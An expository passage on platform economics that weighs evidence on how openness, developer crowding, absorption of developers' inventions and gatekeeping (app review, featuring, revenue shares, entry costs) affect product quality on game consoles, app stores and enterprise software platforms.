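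The timing also fits the theory, because the console was about six years old and faced several competitors. But Atari itself released two of the most notorious disappointments, its versions of *Pac-Man* and *E.T.*, in 1982. Free riding doesn't explain those well, because the platform's owner has more to lose from a ruined reputation than any outside developer. Home computers that could also play games were becoming cheap at the same time. Shops had ordered more cartridges than they could sell and had to discount them heavily, which would have hurt game makers even if every cartridge had been excellent. The crash also reached rival consoles. Either buyers had lost faith in video games altogether, which would mean the shared reputation extended well beyond one platform, or the crash had another cause.

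The crash shows that a platform with a huge audience can collapse while outsiders are flooding it with poor products, but it can't show how much of the collapse those products caused. There was no comparable console market without them.

*Threes*, a puzzle game in which players slide numbered tiles together, is a much clearer example of copying. Two people spent 14 months developing it, and it won an Apple Design Award in 2014. Cennamo and Santaló report that clones appeared within six days of its release on the iPhone, and that some reached prominent positions in the App Store's rankings. The imitators already knew the idea was fun, which had been the hardest thing to find out.

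The case shows that copying could be very fast on a mature store and that copies could find an audience. It is harder to say how much the makers of *Threes* lost, because some people who downloaded a clone would never have paid for the original, and some may have discovered the original through a clone. A single case also can't show the effect on incentives, since the makers had finished their game before anyone copied it. The relevant loss would be the next game of this kind that somebody decided not to spend 14 months on, which nobody can observe. *Threes* is also famous because it was unusually good. Most apps probably attract no imitators, so a typical developer may face much less risk of being copied, though a developer hoping to make something excellent should expect more.

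### Other reasons satisfaction might fall

User satisfaction could decline on an ageing console even if every developer worked as hard as before. Weaker developers might arrive later, as Boudreau's figures on successive groups of entrants suggested, or good developers might leave. Cennamo and Santaló quote Stephane Kasriel, then head of the freelance marketplace Upwork, on what happens there when too many people bid for the same jobs: prices fall, the best freelancers go elsewhere, and quality drops until customers leave as well. They offer this as an example of the tension, but it differs from free riding because average quality can fall as the mix of freelancers changes, even if nobody does worse work.

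The lower effort on mature consoles is not enough to show free riding, because late arrivals might simply be less diligent. The 2016 working paper by Cennamo, Gu and Zhu accounts for lasting differences between studios, so its result does not just reflect weak studios replacing strong ones. The same studio tended to use a smaller team when the console's owner had more hits in the genre. This makes a change in incentives more plausible on consoles generally, although the result concerns the owner's hits and not the total number of games.

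A change in who buys the console could also explain lower satisfaction. People who buy a console in its first year tend to be enthusiasts who follow the reviews and know what they like. Later buyers may choose less carefully and end up with games that don't suit them. The number of games would be rising over the same period, perhaps because of these new buyers. Fürstenau and colleagues found that kind of reverse influence on the e-commerce platforms they studied. An influx of casual players could therefore both bring in more games and lower satisfaction, so generativity could appear to lower satisfaction even if it didn't.

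Stricter judgement by players is harder to rule out. A racing game released in a console's first year competes with perhaps two others. By the fifth year, players compare a new one with the best of thirty, and a game that would once have impressed them seems ordinary. This would produce much the same pattern as free riding, because the comparison gets harder as games accumulate and so would matter most on mature consoles. It would also hurt more when a rival console had impressive games of its own. But stricter judgement can't directly explain why developers put less effort into their games, so the results for effort and marketing are the most useful for separating the two explanations.

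One rival explanation for those results is that consoles are regularly replaced. Marchand (2016), in *The Power of an Installed Base to Combat Lifecycle Decline*, counts about eight generations of consoles between 1972 and 2014, with a new one roughly every six years. Studios know that a replacement is coming, and may move their best people to it while continuing to sell cheaper games for the old machine. Effort on the old console would then fall because it would soon be replaced, whatever other developers were doing. This would explain the whole finding only if the shift were stronger on consoles with more new games.

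Cennamo, Ozalp and Kretschmer found in *Platform Architecture and Quality Tradeoffs of Multihoming Complements* that games lose quality when studios port them to a console with complex hardware. Studios have the most reason to release a game on several consoles when those consoles all have large audiences, which is also when consoles compete intensely. Some of the lower satisfaction under strong competition could therefore come from studios struggling with the conversion rather than free riding.

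The evidence favours some loss of incentive on mature consoles, because several measures moved in the direction that free riding predicts and no single alternative easily explains them all. The $36.5 million estimate is much less certain because it depends on attributing the loss to free riding, and late buyers, tougher comparisons or an approaching new console could each account for part of it.

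### When new sellers improved quality

*Smaller Slices of a Growing Pie* (Reshef, 2023) found the opposite effect on quality on another kind of platform, the review site Yelp's marketplace for takeaway food. In 2018 Yelp signed a deal with the delivery service Grubhub that added all of Grubhub's restaurants to the marketplace. The number of restaurants rose from under 60,000 to more than 80,000 in a few weeks. The existing restaurants had done little to bring about this influx, so its effects on them are easier to identify. Reshef compared existing restaurants in cities where many new ones appeared with those in cities where the number hardly changed.

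*Expanding markets* (2024), the American Economic Association's account of the study, gives the main results. Weekly users rose by more than 36 percent in the cities with many newcomers, compared with the others, and the existing restaurants' weekly revenue rose by up to 4.5 percent on average. Revenue rose by up to 15.8 percent for the highest-rated restaurants but fell by as much as 9.2 percent for low-rated ones. The existing restaurants' ratings then improved by roughly 1 percent more than in the other cities, an improvement associated with about 3 percent more revenue.

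In the illustration's terms, the newcomers raised each restaurant's private gain from quality, because more people were searching, could see every restaurant's rating, and moved towards the better ones. A restaurant with poor ratings could not rely on the marketplace's good reputation. If that explanation is right, whether sellers free ride depends on how easily buyers can identify good work and reward the person who did it, as well as on the number of sellers.

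Ratings alone don't explain the difference from consoles, since critics and players review games as well. Repeat business may matter more. A restaurant that improves its food can expect the same customer back next week, while a studio usually sells each person one copy of a game. Most of the restaurants also had customers outside Yelp, so they had a reputation of their own to protect. The newcomers were established businesses that Grubhub already served, whereas on a console the worry is about the newcomers a large audience attracts.

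The 1 percent rise in Yelp ratings is small, and could partly reflect new customers who gave more generous scores. Reshef's comparison also covers only the existing restaurants, so it does not show whether the average meal on Yelp got better once the newcomers' food is included. It does show that existing sellers can do better work after a sudden increase in sellers, which the free-riding effect alone would not predict.

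### How typical are consoles?

A platform's age is unusually easy to study in consoles because each generation has a launch date and, some years later, a successor, so researchers can watch several platforms go through the same stages. Marchand regards the industry as a good example of a cyclical platform market and argues that many two-sided markets share its main features. But a phone's app store does not start again every six years. New models run the old apps, the audience carries over, and it is unclear when the store became mature in the theory's sense.

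Competition is also easier to measure when there are few console makers. If two or three consoles compete for the same players, a gain for one is usually a loss for another, and researchers can measure the pressure from rivals fairly directly. This is harder for a platform that has no close competitor or whose users use several platforms at once.

The number of developers is probably the more important difference. A console receives perhaps a few hundred new games a year, so a large publisher can reasonably think its own work affects the console's reputation. An app store receives hundreds of thousands of new apps a year. In the illustration, a developer's share of the 30 is 3 when there are ten developers and practically nothing when there are 100,000. On a platform that large, almost no developer has a reason to protect the shared reputation, whatever the platform's age, and developers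 invest only if the private gain covers the cost. If so, free riding on reputation would be severe from early on and would change little as the store grew, while copying and crowding could still get worse.

Buyers of console games also took a larger risk than people who try free apps. They paid around $50 before they knew whether they would like a game, so they had good reason to rely on the console's general reputation. A free app takes a few minutes to try, so a bad one does less damage to trust, although people who have tried several bad ones may stop looking.

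Consoles have since moved in this direction. In June 2017 Microsoft launched Game Pass, which gives Xbox owners a changing library of hundreds of games for a monthly fee. Research on Xbox data from 2020 to 2022, covered in Platform Papers' *How Engagement is Reshaping Video Game Platforms*, found that highly rated hits mattered far less for playing time than for sales. For an owner that earns its money from subscriptions, a steady supply of games that people keep playing may be worth more than a few excellent ones, and an estimate of lost revenue for first-rate games would miss much of what the owner cares about. A poor game also probably does less harm to the next studio's sales, because a subscriber who dislikes it loses time rather than $50.

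## How far to open, and how long developers keep their inventions

A developer's incentive to invest depends partly on terms the platform's owner set before the developer arrived. The owner decides how much of its own technology outsiders may use, and what happens later to an outsider's successful product. Sharing more technology lets outsiders make more, but the owner gives away things it could have charged for. When the owner copies a popular app into the operating system, every other developer can build on the new feature, but the app's developer loses sales.

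Parker and Van Alstyne (2018), in *Innovation, Openness, and Platform Control*, use one mathematical model to study both how far to open a platform and how long developers keep their inventions. In the model, the platform owner absorbs an invention by adding it to the core and letting every developer use it. Microsoft did this with disk defragmentation, encryption, streaming media and web browsing, and then published interfaces that let other programs use them. The network equipment maker Cisco also absorbs inventions, and one of its executives told Parker and Van Alstyne that developers "don't like it but realize it's good for the ecosystem".

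### The owner's profit

The basic model has one owner, one developer and one user, and two stages of equal length:

1. The owner opens part of its platform to the developer for free.
2. The developer uses that material to make products, sells them to the user and pays the owner half of the revenue.
3. The owner absorbs those products and opens them as material for the second stage.
4. The developer makes new products from them, again paying half. The owner absorbs these too, and the model ends.

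| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| V | What the user would pay for the platform with nothing added | 100 |
| σ (sigma) | The share of V that the owner opens | The owner chooses |
| t | How long the developer has exclusive rights to a product | The owner chooses |
| δ (delta) | What a benefit worth 1 after time t is worth today, equal to e^(−rt), where r is the rate at which people discount the future | Follows from t |
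| v | The user's value for one unit of the developer's output | 16/15, or about 1.07 |
| k | How much output the developer gets from reusing open material | 20 |
| α (alpha) | How quickly returns diminish, between 0 and 1 | ½ |
| y₁, y₂ | The developer's output in stages one and two | Follow from the rest |
| p | The price of one unit of that output | Follows from v and δ |

The developer's output depends on how much open material there is to work with:

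y₁ = k(σV)^α and y₂ = k(y₁)^α

The second stage uses the output of the first as its raw material. Because α is less than 1, returns diminish. With α at ½, four times as much material only doubles the output.

The price a developer can charge depends on when the platform owner absorbs the product, because users can wait until it is free. If a product worth v will be free after time t, waiting for it is worth δv today to a patient user, where δ is the discount factor over t. The developer can therefore charge at most p = v(1 − δ), which is the full v if the owner never absorbs the product (δ = 0) and zero if the owner absorbs it immediately (δ = 1).

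The owner's profit is

π = (1 − σ)V + ½py₁ + δ½py₂

The three terms of the platform owner's profit are sales of the part of the platform it kept closed, its half of first-stage revenue, and its half of second-stage revenue, discounted because it comes later. Most real platforms take less than half, but Parker and Van Alstyne report that the split doesn't affect the direction of their results.

### A worked case

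With the invented values in the table, the owner does best by opening a quarter of its platform and choosing a protection period that makes δ equal to ¼. The developer then has 25 units of material and makes 20 × √25 = 100 units of output. The second stage yields 20 × √100 = 200 units. The price is 0.80, and the owner earns 75 from the platform, 40 from the first stage and 20 from the second, for a total of 135, compared with 100 if the platform were entirely closed.

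Keeping σ at a quarter and changing only the date of absorption gives these results:

| When the owner absorbs | δ | Price | First-stage royalty | Second-stage royalty, discounted | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1.07 | 53.3 | 0 | 128.3 |
| At the best time | ¼ | 0.80 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 135.0 |
| Sooner than that | ½ | 0.53 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 128.3 |
| At once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75.0 |

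Opening the platform matters more than timing here. It adds about 28 to the closed platform's profit even if the owner never absorbs anything, and good timing adds about 7 more. The owner can also open too much. With δ still at ¼, opening half of the platform brings in about 130, while opening all of it brings in about 108.

### Neither endless nor zero

The general rule for the date is Parker and Van Alstyne's first proposition:

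δ* = ½(1 − y₁/y₂) if y₂ is greater than y₁, and 0 otherwise

Absorbing developers' inventions sooner lowers the price of first-stage products but brings the second stage closer. When the second stage would produce no more than the first, the loss from lower prices always exceeds the gain from reaching the second stage earlier, so the owner should let developers keep their rights forever. When the second stage would produce more, as in the example, permanent protection loses that output, because nobody can build on the first-stage products.

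Absorbing immediately is never best, because the price would be zero and the owner's half share would be worth nothing. The formula also keeps δ at or below ½, because above that point earlier absorption reduces the royalties from both stages. The price therefore never falls below half of v.

Earlier research on patents often recommended very long protection. Parker and Van Alstyne reach a different answer because in their model developers build new inventions from earlier ones. Their early conference version, *Managing Platform Ecosystems* (Parker and Van Alstyne, 2008), describes the conflict more simply. A platform that absorbs developers' inventions early drives developers away, but absorbing them late delays the platform's growth.

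The proposition gives δ, and converting it to months requires a discount rate. At 10 percent a year, δ takes about seven years to fall to ½, so no owner should absorb an invention sooner than that. Cisco and the German business software company SAP have used a window of 18 to 24 months, which Parker and Van Alstyne consider far more realistic for software than a 20-year patent. That window fits the formula only if people discount software by at least about 30 percent a year, which they may well do, since software ages quickly.

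The best choices also change with the platform and the products on it:

- If the platform's own value V doubles, the owner opens half as large a share. The developer still gets 25 units of material, which is all the owner wants to give away.
- If developers' products are worth more to users, the owner opens more and protects them for longer. SAP gave the payroll company ADP a longer exclusive period to attract it to SAP's cloud platform.
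- If open material is easier to reuse, the owner opens more, but the period of protection stays the same, because reuse raises output in both stages at the same rate.
- If inventions fail more often, the owner opens less and waits longer. A second stage requires success in the first, so royalties already coming in look better than a gamble on later products.

The share can exceed 100 percent, meaning the owner spends more on helping developers than its platform is currently worth. Parker and Van Alstyne compare this to the losses Facebook and Twitter ran up before going public.

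### What a social planner would choose

A social planner in economics is an imaginary decision-maker who cares about the total value created, regardless of who receives it. The price and the royalty only move money from one party to another, so the planner ignores them. Parker and Van Alstyne's second proposition is that the planner opens more of the platform than the owner would and ends protection of developers' inventions sooner.

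In the example, the platform and its products are worth 260 in total under the owner's choices, and would be worth about 615 under a planner who opened everything and absorbed products at once. But the planner sets a price of zero, so developers would earn nothing, which is workable only because products cost nothing to make in the basic model. Once Parker and Van Alstyne add development costs, the planner has to let developers charge for long enough to recover them. The higher those costs are, the closer the planner's choices and the owner's become.

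It follows that a platform owner does not necessarily do harm by copying its developers' inventions. Parker and Van Alstyne suggest that regulators ask whether the owner then shares what it copied with other developers. The companies that helped fund the research include SAP, Cisco and Microsoft, which all absorb their developers' inventions.

### Would developers accept these terms?

Developers could avoid the owner by building on an open standard, which no firm controls. Nobody would tax them or take their inventions, and each developer could choose whether to open its code when a stage ended.

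Parker and Van Alstyne treat this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. A developer that keeps its code closed can charge the full v and still use whatever the others have opened. So all developers keep their code closed, and each can build only on its own work. If N developers had opened their code, each would have made N^α times as much in the second stage.

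A platform owner can solve the problem with a contract that makes all developers open their code. In Parker and Van Alstyne's fifth proposition, developers prefer such a contract once there are at least 2^(1/α) of them, which is four when α is ½. In the worked case, three are enough.

But this comparison leaves out the owner's share of the revenue. If the owner takes half, and absorbs the second stage's products as well as the first's, developers in the worked case do as well as on the open standard only when there are at least 36 of them. Competition among them would raise that number. Parker and Van Alstyne also acknowledge that developers who expected to deal with each other for many more stages might learn to share without an owner.

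### When outsiders beat employees

An owner can also keep its platform closed and develop everything itself. *Platform Ecosystems* (Parker, Van Alstyne and Jiang, 2017) compares this with an open contract while letting the number of developers vary.

With N developers the first stage produces N times as much, but competition divides the price by about N, so the owner's first-stage royalty doesn't change. In the second stage each developer can build on the work of all N, which multiplies the royalty by N^α. In the worked case, four developers would double the second-stage royalty from 20 to 40. More developers also make earlier absorption worthwhile. With four, the best δ rises from 0.25 to about 0.37. If a product loses half its value to people with each year they wait, protection falls from 24 months to about 17.

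In-house development has three advantages. The owner gives nothing away, its staff can use the whole platform and not just the open part, and it can charge full price because no product ever becomes free. In the worked case, in-house development brings in about 244, compared with 135 from opening the platform to one outsider. The owner would need 42 outside developers to match the in-house figure if it kept its earlier choices of σ and δ, and fewer if it adjusted them to the larger number of developers.

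Parker and colleagues prove that such a break-even point always exists. They call the result inverting the firm, because value creation moves from inside the company to outside it. The comparison rests on the doubtful assumption that the number of in-house developers stays fixed while the number of outsiders grows, when a rich owner could hire 42 people. Parker and colleagues answer that the owner doesn't know who all the useful developers are. Those it could find might refuse to negotiate, because describing an idea to a powerful owner lets the owner steal it. A standard contract avoids the problem because a developer can start work without telling anyone.

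Network effects lower the break-even point. If each round of new users attracts developers who bring in half as many new users, the rounds add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, which doubles the number of developers. The open platform also has more users to sell to.

Competition from rival platforms leads the owner to open more of its platform, because the owner can charge less for the platform itself and so loses less revenue by giving part of it away. In the worked case, one equal rival would raise the best share to open from a quarter to a half, but would not change how long developers' inventions are protected.

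Parker and colleagues also report that openness first rises with the number of developers, then falls once price competition between them outweighs the benefit of building on each other's work. In the worked case, however, the best amount to open rises from 25 with one developer to about 32 with four, and keeps rising as more join. I would therefore give the predicted rise and fall less weight than the other predictions.

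### Access and control in handheld computing

In *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, Boudreau followed 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004 to see how opening a platform affected how quickly new devices appeared on it. The outside developers were hardware firms that made devices that ran on another company's operating system.

Some owners gave other companies access to their operating systems. Palm licensed its system to Handspring and Sony, which sold handhelds that competed with Palm's. Others gave up some control over the operating system itself. Psion, a British manufacturer, moved its system into Symbian, a company it owned jointly with Nokia and other phone makers.

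Granting more access to hardware firms sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times, depending on how much access the owner gave and how. Giving up control also helped, but the additional effect was about a tenth as large. One likely reason is that a firm needs only a licence to make a device, so a vote on the system's future changes little about what it can make this year.

This is better evidence for the first of the owner's decisions than any example of a single successful platform. But owners choose when to open, and one that expects its system to take off may license it more freely. Licensing would then look like the cause of the growth. The sample is also only twenty-one systems, and fewer still gave up control. A count of new devices doesn't show whether they were good or whether the owner made money.

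The fivefold figure describes the output of a whole system, not the pace of each developer, so it doesn't contradict the slower software updates that Boudreau later found in the same industry.

Karp and O'Mahony (2021), in *From proprietary to collective governance*, found less benefit from opening access alone. It did not bring in outside contributors as long as it was unclear who led the platform. Contributions rose after the participants set up a structured process for making decisions together, and outsiders then began to lead projects. These results may differ from Boudreau's because the device makers he studied could sell what they built under their own names, while people who contribute to a shared core have more reason to care who controls it.

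### The inverted U

Several researchers have found that innovation rises with openness up to a point and then declines, a pattern called an inverted U. Parker and Van Alstyne cite Boudreau's handheld results and a study by Laursen and Salter as evidence for it. Laursen and Salter, however, studied how many outside sources of ideas British manufacturers used, not how open a platform was.

Parker and Van Alstyne present the pattern as a sign that owners can find a best level of openness. In their model, though, the owner's profit rises and then falls with openness, while innovation keeps rising. If the owner in the worked case opened everything, first-stage output would double to 200, but profit would fall to about 108. The owner stops at a quarter because of the sales it would lose by opening further.

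A decline in innovation itself must have a cause that the model doesn't include. Possible causes are crowding and the owner's own behavior, since it may invest less in a core that it can no longer charge much for. An owner would need to know whether openness reduces innovation or only its own sales. If it reduces only sales, a subsidy or a larger royalty could make up for the loss. If it reduces innovation, the owner should stop at the point where more openness would mean fewer new products, even when opening further is free.

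Phones are a loose example of the same tradeoff. Parker and colleagues note that Apple's more closed system has commanded higher prices, while the more open Android overtook it in number of apps in 2014. But the two differ in many other ways, including how many people can afford the handsets.

### What the models leave out

In both models, every unit of developers' output has the same value v, however many developers there are. This assumption rules out the generativity tension. If products get worse as the number of developers, N, rises, v falls. In the worked case, going from one developer to four raises the owner's royalties from 60 to 80 if the owner keeps its earlier choices. A 25% fall in the average value of products would cancel that gain.

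Parker and Van Alstyne come close to this point when they discuss Atari, whose platform they consider too open given how little value many of its developers added. But they treat the low value as given, whereas in Cennamo and Santaló's account openness helped to lower it. A damaged reputation would also reduce V, the platform's own value, though V doesn't depend on the developers in either model.

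Developers in the models don't choose how hard to work, either. They only accept or refuse the contract, and the formula determines their output. So they can't respond to the approaching end of protection by putting in less effort, as some real developers presumably would.

The most important omission may be that the owner could break its word, since both models assume a contract that binds it. In the worked case, once the first-stage products have sold at 0.80, the owner would gain by absorbing them immediately. The second-stage royalty is worth only 20 today because it is far off, but the owner would collect 80 if it could start the second stage at once. Users would lose the head start they paid for, and developers would lose any new customers they still hoped to sell to.

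Once users and developers expect this, the first-stage price falls towards zero and there is little to share. The owner therefore needs to make its promise credible, which it might do through a long record of keeping promises or a contract that a court would enforce.

### SAP's published roadmap

SAP published a roadmap covering the next 18 to 24 months. It marked out what the company called white space, functions that anyone was free to develop and that SAP promised not to copy during that time. Afterwards SAP could absorb any of them. Knowing this helps a developer decide whether to spend a year on a product, even if the window is short.

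Apple has offered no such period. Parker and colleagues quote its 2014 standard developer licence, in which Apple reserved the right to compete with its developers' apps and to use their code without paying them.

A roadmap's legal force determines how far a developer can rely on it. SAP's *Legal Notice* now describes information about its future plans as "not a commitment, promise, or legal obligation", and SAP can change those plans at any time without notice. Slides that SAP (2021) used to present its public roadmap tool also warn readers against undue reliance on them. Large companies attach similar disclaimers to almost any statement about the future. A partner such as ADP can negotiate firmer terms, but a small developer usually can't, so it depends on SAP wanting to be trusted in the future.

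Developers seem to take this risk into account. Huang, Ceccagnoli and colleagues, in *Participation in a Platform Ecosystem*, followed 1,201 small software companies from 1996 to 2004. Companies were more likely to join a platform if they had intellectual property rights or strengths that the platform owner would find hard to copy, such as established sales and service. Either one seemed to make up for a lack of the other. This would be consistent with developers protecting themselves instead of relying on the owner's restraint. Another possible explanation is that companies with patents are better run, and so more attractive as partners.

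An owner can also hurt developers without copying them, by restricting access after they have built on the platform. The models leave this out because in them the owner sets σ once and keeps to it. According to Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026), SAP began enforcing a new policy on June 9, 2026 that stops other firms' AI agents from acting through its APIs except by routes SAP endorses. The policy's text had no exemption for existing integrations. Forrester, a research firm that advises corporate buyers, expected the policy to reduce trust in SAP, leading to slower commitments and harder negotiations.

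SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, describes the company's position differently. In *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (Tredger, 2026), he says that SAP follows an open strategy and that other firms' agents can work with its systems through a gateway. Both accounts can be accurate, because SAP controls the gateway that lets outsiders in. A developer who had built an agent in one of SAP's white spaces could have kept its exclusive rights for the full 24 months and still lost the access its product needed.

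## Screening, promotion and entry costs as ways to protect quality

SAP uses its gateway to choose which firms' software agents can reach its customers' systems. Researchers call this kind of control gatekeeping, in which a platform's owner screens who may join and which products they may offer. An owner can use gatekeeping for its own ends, but also to protect quality when crowding and free riding have weakened developers' incentives to do good work.

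The owner can also rank and feature products, change its share of developers' revenue, supply tools, and raise or lower the cost of entry. In the earlier illustration, making a game well cost each of the ten developers on a mature platform 10, but each could expect only 7 back, with 4 as a private gain and 3 as a share in the platform's better reputation. To get good games from them, the owner would have to shut out anyone who skimps, add more than 3 to the private gain, or cut the cost by more than 3.

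Apple has tried most of these methods in the App Store. Cennamo and Santaló treat the store as a model of rules that adapt as a platform ages. They credit Apple's changes with rewarding developers more for quality, but do not measure this effect. The changes also came close together, so it would be hard to trace an improvement to any one of them.

| Apple's policy | Date | Evidence that it raised quality |
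|---|---|---|
| Staff review every app before sale | July 2008, when the store opened | Counts of rejections, with no comparison to a store without review |
| Developers keep 85 percent of a subscription after its first year, up from 70 | Announced June 2016 | Inferred from the incentive |
| Apple rejects apps built from commercial templates | 2017 | Inferred |
| Redesigned store, with changes to search and an "app of the day" | September 2017 | Inferred |

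### Admission and review

Admission rules apply to developers before they have anything to sell. Nintendo, which revived the American console market after the crash of 1983, licensed publishers and generally limited each to five games a year. The limit gave publishers little reason to flood the console with low-quality games, but it also held back publishers that had more than five good ones.

Apple's admission rules are much looser. Anyone can enrol for $99 a year, and Apple reported more than 306,000 new developers and 138,000 rejected enrolments in 2025 (*The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions*, 2026). It also closed 193,035 developer accounts that year, all but 333 of them for fraud. These rules keep out fraudsters but do almost nothing to keep out honest developers who make poor apps.

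Apple reviews each app individually. In 2025 its reviewers examined 9.1 million submissions, including updates, and rejected 2.1 million, or 23 percent, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. About 1.35 million rejections were for breaking the performance guidelines, which cover crashes and unfinished apps, and 416,000 were for breaking the design guidelines, which cover copycats, spam and apps that do very little. A submission can break several guidelines at once. Apple counted 371,000 submissions, about 4 percent of the total, as copies, spam or otherwise misleading.

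App review sets a minimum standard. This eases part of the generativity tension, because buying one broken or dishonest product makes people warier of every other developer. But a dull racing game that works will still pass, and a developer who wants to skimp can aim just above the minimum. Copies that get through seem to stay, since Apple removed only 279 apps under its copycat guideline and 418 under its spam guideline in the whole year.

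The main drawbacks of screening are the time it takes reviewers, the wait for developers and mistaken rejections. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them, so it permanently keeps out fewer submissions than it rejects.

Gatekeeping may also change how developers treat each other. Zhang, Li and Tong (2022), in *Platform governance matters*, examined whether developers who compete for the same users share knowledge. Their natural experiment was the jailbreak of iOS 7, which let users install apps that Apple had not approved and so loosened Apple's control without its consent. They conclude that strong control can encourage developers' innovation rather than depress it. One plausible reason is that developers who explain a technique in public also help imitators, and they have less to fear from imitators whose apps must pass review. But a jailbreak affects only the users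 who install it, and sharing knowledge does not necessarily lead to better apps.

### Search, charts and featured apps

After an app passes review, users still have to find it. In 2013, they could search by keyword, look for an app they already knew by name, as a bank's customers presumably do, or browse top lists, which apparently ranked apps by downloads over the previous 24 hours (Bresnahan, Davis and Yin, 2015, *Economic Value Creation in Mobile Applications*). Appearing on a top list brought an app more downloads, which helped keep it there. Bresnahan and colleagues found that these ways of finding apps favoured established consumer companies over start-ups, even though the start-ups had no obvious technical or marketing weakness.

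Better search should make quality more rewarding for developers, because a good app from an unknown developer can then reach the people who would like it. This is the argument for Apple's redesign. But developers can try to manipulate any ranking rule. In 2025 Apple blocked almost 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews, and kept about 11,500 apps off its charts and 7,800 out of its search results.

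Featured placement is a form of selective promotion, in which the owner gives particular products extra attention. If a feature in the illustration is worth 40 to a developer, and a good game has a one in ten chance of being featured, the expected private gain rises from 7 to 11 and all ten developers have reason to make good games. If the catalogue grows until the chance is one in fifty, the feature adds only 0.8 and none of the developers has reason to make a good game. An owner that promotes a handful of apps a day will therefore influence effort much less in a store with two million apps than in a small one.

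The platform owner also has to choose what to promote. Promoting a good but little-known app probably adds more to the platform than promoting a hit, which will sell anyway. According to Cennamo and Santaló, Apple also works directly with a few developers who are investing in new functions of the phone. This may be sensible, but other developers then face a stronger rival, and they can't easily tell whether Apple's editors preferred the rival's app for its quality or because it shows off Apple's hardware.

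### Revenue shares

Changing the revenue split affects developers who are already selling. Under the standard terms of 2016, a developer with a $10 monthly subscription received $7 a month during a subscriber's first year and $8.50 a month afterwards. The developer received $42 from a subscriber who left after six months and $186 from one who stayed for two years. At the old rate of 70 percent throughout, the two-year subscriber would have brought the developer $168.

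So the lower fee added $18, or about 11 percent. Most of the reward for keeping a customer came from the subscription itself, which pays the developer only as long as the customer is content. A studio that sells a $50 game receives its $35 whether or not the buyer ever plays it again. Moving developers to subscriptions therefore does much more than the 85-15 split to weaken the incentive to skimp on quality. The split adds no incentive for developers in Apple's small business program, who now pay 15 percent from the first day.

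Apple gives up revenue by paying developers more for retaining subscribers. The policy also disadvantages some developers, because subscriptions suit products that people use every week. A puzzle game that someone finishes in a fortnight may be excellent but poorly suited to a monthly fee, so the policy discourages developers from making it.

### Tools and exclusive games

Developer tools can lower the cost of making a good product as well as the cost of making any product. A tool that cut the extra cost of quality from 10 to 6 would give all ten developers in the illustration reason to invest in quality. A tool that only made a minimal game cheaper would bring in more developers but would not change whether they invest in quality.

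In *Strategic openness*, Sobota, de Reuver and colleagues (2026) studied whether tools attract developers. They followed six consoles from Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo between 2005 and 2015, a total of 139 quarterly observations. On average, about ten outside developers joined a console each quarter. The researchers measured tools by the number of game engines available for each console. Game engines are software that handles things like graphics, sound and physics. They also measured the range of genres on each console and its share of all the exclusive games released.

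Each additional game engine was associated with about 13 percent more new developers in the following quarter and about 12 percent more new games. A console whose share of exclusive games was ten percentage points higher attracted about 18 percent more new developers. The range of genres had no detectable effect, which counts somewhat against the idea that variety itself draws developers.

Exclusive games are a kind of selective support, since platform owners often pay for them. Sobota and colleagues interpret them as a signal that the console has a commercial future, and the signal was stronger when the exclusives were in genres where exclusives were rarer. Both results concern how many developers joined, not how good their games were. With only six consoles, the results may also partly reflect engine makers and exclusive deals following the consoles already expected to do well. Sobota and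 colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by using each quarter's figures to predict the next.

### The cost of entry

The clearest evidence on entry costs comes from *Amateurs Crowds & Professional Entrepreneurs as Platform Complementors* (Boudreau, 2018). In its model, professionals join a platform if they expect enough revenue, so lower entry costs let in slightly weaker professionals and reduce the minimum quality a little. Amateurs join if their enjoyment of making an app exceeds the bare minimum cost of making one. Because they need no revenue, there is no minimum quality for them. As the cost falls, the number of developers should rise gradually, then jump once enjoyment alone covers the cost. Boudreau calls this the bottom falling out of the market.

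He tested this on 693,541 apps from 192,372 developers in the App Store in mid-2013, divided into 503 narrow categories such as Sudoku games and heart monitors. Apple's fee and rules were the same in every category, so he needed a measure of how hard each kind of app was to make, and he used the file size of the smallest app in the category. Since Apple's review made every app meet the same technical standards, the smallest one roughly showed how little code a working app of that kind required.

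The jump in the number of developers came where a category's smallest app was about 0.063 megabytes. Above that size, a category whose smallest app was 0.01 megabytes smaller had only one or two more developers. Below it, the same difference was associated with about 210 more. Categories above the threshold averaged 362 developers, and those below it averaged 856. Games seemed to reach the jump at a higher cost than other apps, which fits the model because game developers were more likely to say in a survey that they developed for fun.

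Most of the added apps had an average rating below one star or no rating at all. Yet leading apps in the crowded categories released new versions at least as often as leading apps elsewhere, and their prices were only slightly lower, if at all. Categories below the threshold also had more highly rated apps, with 269 rated 4.5 or higher compared with 111 above it. An app with only a few ratings can score highly by chance, but there were still 2.4 more highly rated apps per category among those with at least 500 ratings.

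This seems to contradict Boudreau's earlier work on pocket computers, where newcomers in the same genre slowed everyone's updates. The results probably differ because a rival has to win customers to crowd anyone, and most of these amateurs won none. They also joined categories that already had hundreds of developers, where much of the crowding may have happened before they arrived.

The study compares different kinds of app at one moment, so the categories may differ in ways other than cost. The jump in the number of developers remained after controlling for 43 broader categories and past revenue. Boudreau presents the results on quality as exploratory. The extra good apps may have come from lucky amateurs, from amateurs who improved with practice, or from professionals who borrowed amateurs' ideas. Every app in the data had passed Apple's review, so the study covers low-cost entry only where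 apps are screened.

A platform owner that raised its fee to keep amateurs out would have a tidier catalogue. But if the extra hits do come from amateurs, it would also lose about one well-reviewed app for every 350 apps it excluded, and nobody could have identified that app in advance.

### Permissive early, stricter later

Cennamo and Santaló advise owners to be permissive at first and to tighten gatekeeping as the platform matures because, in their view, free riding outweighs the spillover effect only once a platform is mature. For the freelance marketplace Upwork, they suggest this would mean stricter conditions for joining and a higher threshold for the work.

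The advice rests on their study of consoles, which is not a direct test of gatekeeping. A direct test would compare platforms that tightened their rules with similar ones that did not. The App Store is also an imperfect example of gatekeeping. Apple reviewed every app from the first day, and the store still grew quickly. Five years later, in Boudreau's data, a large influx of amateurs did not visibly harm the leading developers.

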